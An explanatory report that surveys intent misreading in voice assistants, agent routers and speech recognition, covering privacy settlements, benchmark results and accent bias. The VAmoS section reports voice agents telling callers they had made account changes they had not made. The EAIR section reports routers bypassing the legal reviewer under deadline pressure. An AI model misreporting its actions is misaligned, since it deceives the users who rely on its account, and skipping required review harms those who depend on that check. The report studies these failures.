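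The plaintiffs in the Apple case alleged that Apple obtained private conversations through Siri without consent and shared some with third parties. Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), owners could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices. Apple also agreed to confirm that it had permanently deleted individual Siri recordings collected before October 2019. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval in September 2025 in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025). Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement* gives January 23, 2026 as the approximate payment date, after an appeal was dismissed. The average payment was about $8 per device, according to Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You*.

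To file a claim, owners had to confirm under oath that Siri had activated by accident at least once during a conversation they meant to be private. This requirement favored people who had noticed an accidental activation, because someone whose phone had recorded a conversation without any visible response would have had no basis for swearing that it happened.

The Google case depended on what the parties called a "False Accept". The court's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* defines this as a device recording audio and sending it to Google because it detected a wake phrase that nobody had spoken. The Apple settlement covers any "unintended Siri activation". The difference matters when a television says "Hey Google". The user didn't intend the activation, but it isn't a False Accept because the phrase was spoken.

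In an October 2022 order in *Kumandan et al v. Google LLC et al*, the court told Google to hand over the whole of each sampled query, not just its opening, partly because the plaintiffs disputed whether the opening was enough to establish a false accept. According to the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026), the court later allowed only people who had bought Google's devices to proceed as a class, on claims that depended on breach of contract. It refused to certify a class based on the recordings themselves.

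The settlement gives buyers four points for each device, up to three devices, and gives one point to people whom the assistant recorded, including members of a user's household. A buyer whose speaker never misfired therefore gets at least four times as many points as another user's relative whom the assistant recorded. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports that users had also objected to receiving advertisements after false accepts.

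The court approved the deal on October 13, 2026. As Rijo reports in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (2026), about 1.49 million people filed claims. Buyers can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people in the privacy group about $2 to $10. The lawyers receive about $22.7 million in fees.

### Voice agents on the telephone

A smart speaker that overhears a television might play the wrong song, but a voice agent on a company's customer line can move money. The agent also can't rely on a wake word, because the caller is supposed to be talking to it from the start. Two benchmarks from Veris AI, a company that builds simulations for testing agents, measure how well such agents handle complete calls.

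*VAmoS Bench*, released by Meyer and colleagues in July 2026, tested eleven voice agents on simulated calls to a bank's card-support line. Each agent went through 100 scenarios three times. The agents completed between 43.0% and 71.0% of calls. A language model graded each call by comparing what the agent had said with what it had done, and the researchers found at least 27 clear mismatches. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered another, but it had only placed the new order.

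The second benchmark, from September, is harder. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 simulated calls to an electricity company's billing line. An AI model plays the caller, who may be calm or angry and makes two to four requests, such as asking whether paperless billing is on and then asking to turn it on. The agent has sixteen tools for checking and changing accounts. To pass, it must verify the caller before using or disclosing account information, make exactly the right account changes, and meet the remaining requirements, such as stating a correct balance.

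Fourteen systems took each call three times. Removing 402 calls affected by faults in the benchmark left 3,798. Completion rates ranged from 17.3% for a cascade built with the Pipecat framework to 44.7% for Grok Voice, whose lead over the next few systems could be due to chance. Agents followed the verification rule in 99.0% of graded calls but made the right account changes in only 54.8%. Misreadings explain only some of these failures. Agents also forgot an agreed action when the caller moved on to the next request, or quoted the wrong policy limit.

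The results for background sound bear more directly on intent:

| Background | Calls completed |
|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

The researchers scaled the background recordings to a common level, so loudness does not explain the difference. Street noise did no measurable harm. The television was playing a technology news programme with clear sentences and periodic gaps, and the agents treated it as the caller. They answered the broadcast or broke off their own replies when they heard it. Nine of the fourteen systems completed fewer than 5% of these calls. Settings explain some of this, because the researchers had connected at least two systems without noise reduction, and an operator who tuned them could probably do better. But an agent also has to determine who is addressing it, which noise reduction does not do.

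The four best systems on the harder benchmark were all speech-to-speech, but this doesn't show that processing audio directly prevents misreadings, because they also used different underlying models from the rest. Among six systems that shared one language model, GPT-4.1 mini, completion ranged from 17.3% to 36.4%. The Pipecat cascade that finished last had the highest score on the July benchmark, with the same language model and suppliers for its speech components. Neither benchmark isolates the effect of accents, which a later section covers using the tau-Voice tests and a dataset from the speaker manufacturer Sonos.

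The agents again had trouble with names. Their shared tool verified callers using Soundex, an old method that matches names by approximate sound. Without it, 336 of the roughly 1,140 calls that passed, including some later excluded, would have failed because the name the agent supplied did not exactly match the one on file. But Soundex requires the first letters to match, so it rejects "Kamila" when the account belongs to "Camila". The two names can sound identical, so a customer rejected for this reason could repeat her name perfectly and fail again.

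Simulated callers were poor judges of whether the agent had done what they asked. They declared their goal met in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of these (54.2%) failed the check against the agent's actions. A caller who hears "your payment is recorded" can't see whether the agent recorded the right amount, so a real customer might not learn of the mistake until the next bill.

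## How agent routers choose a tool, an agent or a model

A clearly typed request, or a spoken one transcribed correctly, still has to reach something that can carry it out. A company's assistant may have hundreds of tools, and a chatbot may have several models that differ in speed and price. A router picks among them, usually before any other part of the system has worked on the request.

In *AgentGate* (Cheng, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a router receives the user's request, a list of candidate agents, and context such as the conversation so far. Each candidate has a name, a description of what it can do, and a list of the arguments it needs. For "cancel Thursday", the candidates might include a calendar agent that "creates, moves and cancels meetings" and a grocery agent that "places and changes deliveries". The router compares the request with these descriptions, so it can easily confuse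 two agents whose developers described them in similar words.

AgentGate's router first picks one of four actions: call one agent, plan a sequence of several, answer the user directly, or stop the request for reasons such as safety or missing authorization. If it picks either of the first two, a second step names the agents and fills in their arguments. Each step has its own confidence score, and the system uses the lower one. For example, if the router gives 0.95 to calling a single agent and 0.60 to the calendar agent being the right one, the whole decision scores 0.60. If that score is below the threshold, a larger model on a remote server makes the decision instead.

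Passing hard cases to a larger model helps when the small one lacks ability, but not much when the request is ambiguous. The larger model receives the same two words and has no further evidence of which Thursday appointment the user meant. None of the four actions is specifically for asking a clarifying question, although a direct answer could include one.

### Flat routing and shortlists

In flat routing, the simplest design, a language model receives the full list of tools and picks from it. Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, measured how well this works as the list grows. They used a workplace assistant's real catalogue of 110 agents and 584 tools for email, scheduling, writing, project tracking and other tasks. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on catalogues ranging from 10 agents with 51 tools to the full set.

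Most of the 4,105 test requests, all written by another language model, were either explicit or implicit. Explicit requests named the tool, as in "send a Gmail", while implicit ones described only the need, as in "email the team about Monday's deadline". Routing of explicit requests stayed above 90% on the study's main measure at every size. Almost all the difficulty was with implicit requests, which are what people usually write. An employee can avoid most routing errors by naming the company's software, but a new employee may not know the names.

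GPT-5.4 routed 39% of implicit requests fully correctly with the smallest catalogue and 17% with the largest. Part of the drop occurred because the test became harder as the average number of valid tools per request doubled, from 1.6 to 3.2. If Gmail is the only email tool, choosing it is the complete answer. If the catalogue also has Outlook, both are valid, and choosing Gmail alone earns only partial credit.

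With the full catalogue, the router chose no valid tool for 31% of requests. This figure is more telling because a user usually needs only one tool that works. Precision, the share of chosen tools that were valid, also fell from 68% to 60%. The extra valid tools can't explain that drop, so some of the decline was due to real selection errors.

A shortlist removes most of the tools before the language model chooses. Gillespie and Perry used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Their shortlister compared the request's embedding with those of all 584 tools and kept the closest 20, which took about 50 milliseconds. They scored this design and several others by F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of valid tools that the router chose).

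| Routing method, GPT-5.4 with all 584 tools | F1 |
|---|---|
| Shortlist by matching keywords | 32.8% |
| Flat routing | 42.1% |
| Choose an agent, then one of its tools | 47.9% |
| OpenAI's built-in tool search | 50.3% |
| Shortlist by embeddings | 52.5% |
| Shortlist that always contains the valid tools | 68.8% |

Shortlisting by keyword matching did worse than using no shortlist because the descriptions of rival products use the same words. Choosing an agent first also adds a point of failure. The right agent was among those chosen 83% of the time, and when it wasn't, the next step could not find the right tool.

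The last row tests what a perfect shortlister could achieve. It scored 79.0% with the smallest catalogue, so a larger catalogue made routing harder even when the right tools were always on the list. The other tools on that list were picked at random, but a real shortlist contains tools that closely resemble the right ones, so the best achievable score in practice is probably lower than 68.8%.

Shortlisting raised the share of requests for which the router chose at least one valid tool from 69% to 80%, but the share routed fully correctly rose only from 17% to 22%. Shortlisting also introduced errors of its own, since the shortlist contained no valid tool for about 9% of requests. When it did contain one, the router chose a valid tool about 88% of the time (0.80 / 0.91). An operator can compare the two error rates to decide whether to improve the shortlisting or the router.

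The most common error in flat routing was choosing a general-purpose agent for a specific request. The catalogue always included a general assistant, a web search agent and a search of company documents, whose descriptions fit almost any request. In 19% of its choices, the router wrongly sent specific requests to these agents, and shortlisting cut this to 4%. Such an error can be hard for a user to notice, because a general assistant given "email the team about Monday's deadline" might write a good email but never send it.

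Gillespie and Perry then repeated the test on 1,435 real requests, which three linguists had labelled. The requests included misspellings, fragments and vague wording, and every system scored lower than before. Shortlisting raised GPT-5.4's F1 from 27.9% to 44.4%, and the other two models ended up within two points of that. Even with a shortlist, 40% of real requests got no valid tool.

For 94% of requests, the linguists had at least one valid tool in common, but they often disagreed about which was best, which may help explain why some errors persist. The study measured only the router's first choice, and a deployed assistant may recover by trying another tool. Newer models than the three tested are now available. The stronger models in the study did better at most catalogue sizes, but their performance declined in much the same way as the catalogue grew.

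### Training a small router on search results

Sending every request through a large language model is slow and expensive. In *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers*, Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to choose among eleven search agents. One agent searches the general web, and the others cover subjects such as finance, health, patents and genomics. The router can choose several agents for one query and also supplies keywords and a date range.

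The researchers first trained it on 56,000 queries labelled by larger models. After this step, it chose exactly the labelled agents 89.4% of the time. But these labels recorded which subject a query seemed to be about, not which agent would find something useful. In a second stage, the model therefore chose agents for 11,000 further queries, the agents ran their searches, and the model received a reward R:

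R = λ_src × R_src + λ_con × R_con

R_con measures how relevant and trustworthy the results were, as scored by a language model. R_src measures how well the choice of agents, keywords and dates fitted the query. The two weights add up to one, and λ_src is the larger. The part of R_src that concerns the choice of agents is:

P = clip(b + α₊ × right − α₋ × wrong − miss, 0, 1)

Here, b is a starting score, "right" is the number of specialist agents the router chose correctly, and "wrong" is the number it chose incorrectly. The miss penalty applies when a query needed a specialist and the router chose none. The clip keeps P between 0 and 1.

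Kondapalli and colleagues set α₋ higher than α₊, so a wrong agent costs more than a right one earns. They did this to discourage the router from choosing too many agents. The reason is easiest to see from the decision to add one more. If the extra agent has a probability p of being right, adding it changes the expected score by p × α₊ − (1 − p) × α₋. This is positive only if:

p > α₋ / (α₊ + α₋)

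Every unnecessary agent means another search to pay for and more irrelevant results to process. If a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good, the router gains by adding any agent that is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong choice does half as much harm, the agent needs more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If it does twice as much harm, the agent needs more than a two-in-three chance.

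Suppose a query needs either the genomics agent or the health agent, and the router has no evidence favouring either. The researchers treat the formula's values as settings to tune, so the ones here are invented. Let b be 0.5, the reward for a correct agent 0.2, and the miss penalty 0.4.

| Agents chosen | Expected score if a wrong agent costs 0.1 | Expected score if a wrong agent costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
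| One of the two | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The router does best by choosing both when the penalty is low and by guessing when it is high. The miss penalty keeps it from sending everything to general web search.

Searching with both agents would cover both possible meanings, much as a diversified page of results does. An operator who sets a high penalty for wrong agents gives up some of that coverage to save money and time. The operator makes this choice when setting the reward, before any user types a query.

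The trained router took 120 milliseconds on average to choose, compared with 684 for Amazon's Nova Lite and 2,457 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It also found mismatches between requests and agents that the topic alone doesn't reveal. For the request "Protein structural analysis for PDB ID 1A1M", both larger models chose the genomics agent, presumably because of the word "protein". The trained router chose the academic agent, which covers the literature on protein structure.

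The evidence that the trained router finds better results overall is weaker than its scores suggest. It averaged 0.771 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.594 for Nova Lite and 0.552 for Haiku. But the researchers scored each list of results against the best ordering of that same list. Ten barely relevant results therefore score a perfect 1, while a list with one excellent result in second place and nothing else of use scores 0.63. The measure penalizes a router for finding nothing relevant or ordering results badly, but not for consistently mediocre results. The gap was widest, 0.918 against 0.539 and 0.490, on queries that the trained router had redirected away from a specialist, and selecting queries this way probably favours it.

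### When the router passes over the right agent

In some systems, agents describe their own abilities and compete for work. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this arrangement in a simulated procurement department. A router had to choose a legal specialist, a commercial specialist or a generalist to review a contract. Each stated how capable it was and how long it would take. A clause in the contract about where data could be stored broke company policy, and only the legal specialist could open the policy documents.

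The researchers ran the test with ten models under eight sets of conditions, three times each. The router did not choose the legal reviewer in 149 of the 240 runs (62.1%). The misrouting rate ranged from 16.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 91.7% for Mistral Large 3. The legal reviewer caught the forbidden clause in 84.1% of the contracts it received, compared with 35.4% for the generalist.

An obvious explanation is that the generalist exaggerated its abilities, but the results don't support this. On average, its ratings of itself were close to its measured performance. The commercial reviewer overrated itself the most and received only about 5% of the contracts. Changing the conditions points to a different cause:

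| Condition | Contracts that bypassed the legal reviewer |
|---|---|
| Standard | 77% |
| No incentive for the generalist to stay busy | 63% |
| Written register of each reviewer's capabilities | 53% |
| No time pressure on the router | 20% |

In one run, the legal reviewer's estimate exceeded a 12-hour limit, so the router gave the contract to the generalist. In most of these failures, the router probably recognized that the contract needed checking against policy but put speed ahead of expertise because its instructions emphasized the deadline. The 20% that remained without time pressure may be closer to real misjudgments about which reviewer the task required.

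Later steps usually limited the damage, and only 6 of the 240 contracts reached approval with the problem undetected. But the reviewer's identity and qualifications reached the approval stage in only 9 runs, so an approver could seldom tell that a generalist had done the work.

Ma and colleagues then added a rule that no contract could be signed without evidence of a proper legal review. In 20 new runs with one model, no contract was signed and all 20 went to a higher authority. Every contract in this test was defective, so the result doesn't show whether the rule would let sound contracts through.

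### ChatGPT's model router

The best-known router of this kind chose between models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, with a router that sent each message to either a fast model or a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. According to the launch announcement, the choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router partly on cases where users switched models, a signal similar to the clicks and reformulated queries that search engines learn from.

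The router broke almost immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that it had been down for part of August 7, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to adjust how the router chose between models and to make clearer which model was answering. Users could not easily tell this technical fault from a classification error, because in both cases a person with a hard question got a quick answer and no explanation.

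Once it was working, the router brought reasoning models to far more people. According to The Decoder, Altman said shortly after launch that their use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. This suggests that many people had not been choosing reasoning models, either because they didn't know about them or because they didn't want to wait. The figures don't measure how often the router chose the right model. To measure that, OpenAI would have to answer the same requests with both models and compare the results, including how users felt about the delay.

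On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed the router from the free plan and from Go, its cheapest subscription. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the release note on "removing automatic model switching for reasoning in ChatGPT" for these users. After that, their messages went to GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected reasoning themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

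OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that the feature might return once the technology improved. The Decoder points to the cost of sending more queries to expensive models and the importance of daily user numbers to OpenAI. These explanations are compatible, because a slower answer costs the operator more and may not suit someone who wanted a quick one. A router that chooses a model only by the difficulty of the question ignores how long the user is willing to wait, which is part of what the user wants.

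### Sensitive conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a second use of routing. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with more care. Users of GPT-4o, an older model that many of them had chosen deliberately, reacted strongly. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that ChatGPT decided whether to switch separately for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

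A user who didn't suspect a switch wouldn't think to ask about it. The router was enforcing OpenAI's decision about which model should answer, not working out which model the user wanted, since the user had already selected one. It could still misread the conversation, for example by treating a novelist's sad scene as a sign of personal distress.

The Decoder reports that the withdrawal in December also removed a safety feature, because the router had been sending messages with signs of psychological distress to models built to deal with them. OpenAI said it made the decision because users preferred ordinary chat.

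### How ChatGPT routes requests now

OpenAI has since returned most of the choice to users. In mid-2026, an OpenAI help page still described automatic switching from Instant, the fast option, to Thinking. Users could turn this feature off, but when it was on, ChatGPT did not always show that it had switched if the reasoning was brief.

In August, OpenAI switched Plus and Pro users to one model for both fast answers and deeper reasoning, with a slider to set the amount of reasoning (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Free users got a Think button. On September 14, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro users but kept switching for safety (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026).

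By late November 2026, the arrangements were as follows:

| Plan | How ChatGPT sets the amount of reasoning |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | Answers quickly unless the user selects Think |
| Plus and Pro | Uses the level the user selects |
| Business | Uses the level the user selects, but can add reasoning to Instant automatically |

The underlying models also differ by plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-5.6 Luna for the Free and Go plans, and GPT-6 Sol for paying users, with GPT-6.2 now replacing Sol as the default. The release notes had announced a move to GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go in October, so OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about which version of Luna those plans use.

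At launch, users could signal to the router that they wanted more reasoning by writing "think hard about this." After the September change, OpenAI warned Plus and Pro users that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" would not move it to a different level, so they have to use the menu. The new design avoids wrong guesses about how much reasoning someone wants, but people must recognize for themselves which questions are hard. Few free users selected a reasoning model before the router existed. The Think button may be easier to find than the old options, but OpenAI has not published how many people use it.

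ChatGPT still guesses intent in other ways. With GPT-6, it can decide whether to answer in text, as a diagram or with an interactive tool such as a bill splitter. According to the release notes, GPT-6 Astra, a more powerful model that works as an agent, is monitored for cases in which it may have misinterpreted its instructions. If the monitor finds one, it may pause or stop the conversation so that the user can review it. This check can catch a misreading after the initial choice, when the agent's actions provide more evidence than the request did.

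### Misreading a request or limiting its cost

A user who gets a poor answer from a fast model may assume that ChatGPT misjudged the question. But a router can estimate correctly that a question needs more thought and still send it to the cheaper model. Suppose reasoning would improve the answer with probability p, an improvement is worth v to the operator, and the reasoning costs an extra c. An operator that considers only these amounts will pay for it when p × v > c, or:

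p > c / v

If the reasoning model costs 2 cents more than the fast model and the operator values an improved answer at 5 cents, the threshold is 40%, so a question with a 30% chance of benefiting goes to the fast model. If the operator valued the improvement at 10 cents, the threshold would be 20%, and the same question with the same estimate would go to the reasoning model. Better training would make the router's estimate of that chance more accurate, but it wouldn't change how much the operator is willing to spend.

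On the $200 Pro plan, someone who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its medium level. The same question could therefore go to different models five minutes apart, although the user's intent hasn't changed. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) also made the smaller GPT-5.4 mini a fallback for paying users who had reached their limits, and let Enterprise customers make it the default for automatic routing. These spending decisions can produce worse answers, but they are not misreadings, because the system hasn't acted on the wrong intent.

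When a workplace router sends a request for an email to a general assistant, the error is almost certainly about intent, since the general assistant need not be any cheaper. The cause is harder to identify when a router avoids a slow legal reviewer, because it may have misread the intent or skipped the reviewer to save time. To tell which, someone has to remove the deadline and repeat the test, as Ma and colleagues did. Users of a commercial chatbot can't run that experiment because they see neither the router's estimate nor the threshold.

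Automatic routing can also come at the customer's expense instead of the operator's. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* notes that when ChatGPT adds reasoning automatically, it may use the customer's reasoning allowance even though Instant is selected. If the router overestimates how hard several easy questions are, an employee may have less of the allowance left for a hard one. A setting called "Higher intelligence" controls this behavior, but an employee who believes Instant never uses the allowance has little reason to look for it.

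## Whose speech is misread

Speech recognizers make more mistakes with some people's speech than with others', and those mistakes affect everything a voice assistant does next. Most studies compare word error rates, which give a missed "please" the same weight as a missed name. The speaker manufacturer Sonos instead measured how often a system understood the whole request. It collected recordings of 1,038 people in the United States reading requests to a music assistant for *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset* (Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues, 2024).

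The requests covered 32 intents. The hardest is playing music, which can need slots for an artist, a song and an album. Of the requests for the other 31 intents, which include commands such as "play louder", 80% have one slot or none. Speakers gave their gender, age and dialect group. Six of the groups were US regions, and the other two were non-native speakers from Asia and from Latin America. The researchers knew the race of only 98 speakers, 50 white and 48 Black.

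The system combined wav2vec 2.0, a speech recognizer from 2020, with a separate model for intents and slots. A request counted as understood only if the system got the intent and every slot right, a measure called exact match. The recognizer got only 2.5% of words wrong on recordings from 572 speakers it had not heard in training. The system reached an exact match for 89% of their requests overall, but for 99% of the simpler commands and 76% of the requests to play music.

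### What the Sonos study found

Sekkat and colleagues compared groups using odds ratios. If p is the probability of an exact match, the odds are p / (1 − p). An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

An odds ratio of 3 means that one group's odds of being understood are three times another's, not that the system is three times as likely to understand that group. Suppose the system understands 75% of one group's requests, which gives odds of 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. A second group with three times those odds has odds of 9, so the system understands 90% of its requests. Per 100 requests, the system misreads 25 from the first group and 10 from the second.

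| Comparison | Odds ratio for an exact match |
|---|---|
| US regional groups, compared with non-native speakers from Asia | About 3 |
| Non-native speakers from Latin America, compared with those from Asia | 1.15 |
| White speakers, compared with Black speakers | 1.59 |
| Ages 9 to 16, compared with 17 to 28 | 0.85 |
| Ages 29 to 41, compared with 17 to 28 | 1.11 |
| Ages 42 to 54, compared with 17 to 28 | 1.48 |
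| Ages 55 and over, compared with 17 to 28 | 1.70 |
| Men, compared with women | 1.05 |

The small advantage for men disappeared once the researchers took dialect into account. Women had supplied 62% of the recordings from the Asian group, which the system understood worst, so part of the dialect gap had shown up as a gender gap. The effect of age also depended on dialect, with the system understanding younger speakers better in the non-native groups and older speakers better in the US regional groups.

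Children's requests failed more often than young adults' overall, but on the simpler commands the difference was too small to rule out chance. This suggests that artist and song names caused many of the errors, although a system that gets 99% of commands right leaves few errors to compare.

These results come from a research system, not a commercial product. The researchers had not tuned it to treat groups equally, and far better recognizers now exist. The speakers also read from a script, close to the microphone in quiet conditions. Reading removes differences in how people would word a request, and accuracy may fall more for some groups than others when they speak spontaneously from across a noisy room.

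### Race and the risk of a misleading comparison

In the best-known study on race, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues ran recorded interviews through five commercial recognizers. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Herron, Richard and colleagues note in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) that race alone did not explain the difference, since the recognizers did about as well with Black speakers from Rochester as with white speakers.

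Meta later built Fair-Speech, a collection of voice commands that is closer than interviews to everyday use of an assistant. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the recordings, which 593 people in the United States were paid to make in their own words. A prompt might ask how they would search for a song. OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 had a word error rate of 9.5% for Black speakers and 4.0% for white speakers.

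Two other results from the same recordings look strange. Men's error rate was about twice women's, at 7.9% against 3.9%. Native English speakers had a higher error rate than everyone else, at 6.1% against 3.8%, whereas most other studies find that recognizers do worse with non-native speakers.

Herron and colleagues suspected that the mix of speakers caused the gender gap, because the men in Fair-Speech were much more likely than the women to be Black. Suppose a recognizer gets 10% of words wrong for Black speakers and 4% for everyone else, regardless of gender. If half the men in a collection are Black but only a tenth of the women are, its average error rate is 7% for men and 4.6% for women.

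A reanalysis of Fair-Speech with three recognizers compared groups that differed in only one respect, such as men and women of the same race, age, income and first language. The overall gaps by gender and age disappeared, but the gap for Black speakers remained. That gap also explained the odd result on first language, since the native English speakers included nearly all the Black speakers, and Black native speakers were the only native group that the recognizers clearly served worse.

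Their criticism applies to the Sonos study as well. Sekkat and colleagues treated each recording as an independent piece of evidence, but a hundred recordings of one person mostly reveal how well a system understands that person. The 5,228 test recordings from the Asian group came from only 32 people. Herron and colleagues estimate how many speakers each group needs:

n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

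δ is the gap researchers want to detect, σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers in a group, and the two z values depend on how much risk of a wrong conclusion the researchers will accept. With typical z values and a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, detecting a 10-point gap requires about 35 speakers per group, and detecting a 5-point gap requires about 140. Recording each person for longer helps only a little, because it doesn't reduce the differences between people.

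By this standard, the Sonos dialect gap is large enough that it is probably real, but the study's very small p-values make it look more certain than it is. The "Asian" group also combines people from South and East Asia, whose accents in English have little in common. The finding that older adults do better is less certain. Voices change little in middle age, so Herron and colleagues treat a difference between two middle-aged groups as a warning that the groups differ in some other way. The Sonos results show such a difference, with an odds ratio of 1.11 for people aged 29 to 41 and 1.48 for those aged 42 to 54.

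Narrower groups allow fairer comparisons but contain fewer people. Fair-Speech has 22 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander speakers and 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers, too few to divide further by age and gender.

### Accents and current voice agents

Calling a company involves a whole conversation, so a voice agent has many chances to mishear the caller. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from three companies on simulated customer-service calls. A language model generated the customer's words, and a speech synthesizer turned them into audio, which all three agents processed directly. To isolate the effect of accents, the researchers ran 114 retail tasks, such as exchanging an item, first with American accents and then with a variety of accents.

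| Agent | Tasks completed, American accents | Tasks completed, varied accents | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 48% | 30% | −18 |
| OpenAI | 71% | 60% | −11 |
| Google | 45% | 44% | −1 |

Accents reduced task completion more on average than background noise or interruptions did. Google's agent was the least affected by accents, but OpenAI's was still a better choice for callers with accents because it completed more tasks, even after losing 11 points.

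The size of xAI's drop is uncertain. When the researchers combined varied accents with noise and interruptions, xAI scored 39%, higher than with accents alone. Noise should not help an agent, so some of the 18-point drop may be due to chance. Ray and colleagues call their accent results only indicative because the voices were synthetic.

They also looked for the cause of failure in 91 calls from across the benchmark. The main obstacle was verifying the customer's identity. Every agent had been told to ask for spellings, but agents still got names and email addresses wrong when callers spelled them letter by letter, and could then do nothing else for those callers.

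In a larger test from September 2026, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026, *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*) varied the voice while keeping the words the same. A speech synthesizer read each of 120 short texts in 24 voices that differed in accent, apparent age and gender. Two commercial models then answered a spoken question about each text.

| Accent of the synthetic voice | OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 | Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live |
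|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

The gaps of 5.7 and 4.8 points mean that error rates nearly double, from 6.2% to 11.9% for OpenAI's model and from 5.4% to 10.2% for Google's. Shamsaie and Modarressi note that Koenecke and colleagues found about the same ratio between Black and white speakers, though the two tests measure different things.

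Small gaps in accuracy can also grow over a conversation. If an agent has a 94% chance of correctly interpreting each of five necessary answers, it has about a 73% chance of getting all five right. At 88% per answer, that chance falls to about 53%. Real callers can repeat themselves, so the actual difference should be smaller, but this may help explain why accents reduce some agents' performance more in complete calls than on single questions.

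All the audit's voices came from one Google synthesizer, so a gap could reflect how that synthesizer imitates a Mandarin accent. OpenAI's model showed the gap too, so it wasn't limited to Google's model processing Google's voices, but the voices themselves could still have caused it. The researchers also compared synthetic and real speech using ten open models. Gaps measured with the synthetic voices predicted those in real conversations well, with a correlation of 0.86. This makes the commercial results more believable but doesn't confirm the exact figures.

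Models that process audio directly may handle accents better than a cascade, which transcribes speech first. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), accented speech lowered task completion by an average of 10 points for cascades, and by 17 for the worst one, but had no significant effect on accuracy for any speech-to-speech model. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a test of speech translation, also found that direct audio models handled the difference between British and Nigerian accents better, although it recorded only four British speakers. Neither result fits easily with τ-Voice, in which two of the three direct audio models lost more than 10 points. An operator that serves people with many accents therefore has to test the particular product rather than rely on the type of system.

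An agent also has to detect when a speaker has finished. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (2026) scored how well systems judge when to speak. The best system scored 0.07 lower with speakers of Indian English than with North Americans, while human listeners scored between 0.84 and 0.87 with every group.

For people who speak to the agent in a language other than English, results depend on the language. *τ-Multilingual* (2026) found that voice agents' task completion rate was 18.8 percentage points lower in Korean than in English and 9.5 points lower in Mandarin, but not significantly lower in Spanish, Portuguese or Hindi. Text systems completed 82.0% of the Korean tasks and voice systems 40.9%, so the tasks were manageable in Korean, though the text and voice systems used different models.

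### Dementia, dysarthria and stuttering

Studies disagree about whether speech recognition is less accurate for older people. Health may matter more than age. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues used two of the smaller Whisper models to transcribe recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa (*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, 2026). These models can run on a laptop without sending private speech elsewhere.

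The word error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for people with no cognitive impairment. It was no higher for people with mild cognitive impairment than for the unimpaired group, and age had no separate effect. The gap between people with dementia and the unimpaired group was widest for smart-home commands, such as turning on a bedroom light, which are among the most useful to someone trying to keep living at home. The gap was smaller with the larger of the two models, so today's best recognizers may do better, but the study didn't test them.

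Errors are much larger for people with dysarthria, whose speech is slurred, slow or imprecise because of damage to the nervous system. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial systems in September 2025 on recordings of people with cerebral palsy or motor neurone disease.

| Severity of dysarthria | Speakers | Lowest word error rate of any system |
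|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% |

Eight speakers are too few for precise estimates, and even people with the same severity label differed greatly. Averaged over the eight systems, the error rate was 49.3% for one person with severe dysarthria and 77.5% for another. General-purpose models that accept audio did no better than ordinary recognizers on severe cases, even though they could potentially use context to guess unclear words. The test also left out phrases of one or two words, so it doesn't show how well the systems would understand "stop" or "lights off".

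For some people with motor impairments, speaking is the only practical way to control a device. A user with a regional accent may be able to adjust their speech so that the device recognizes it, but many people with dysarthria cannot.

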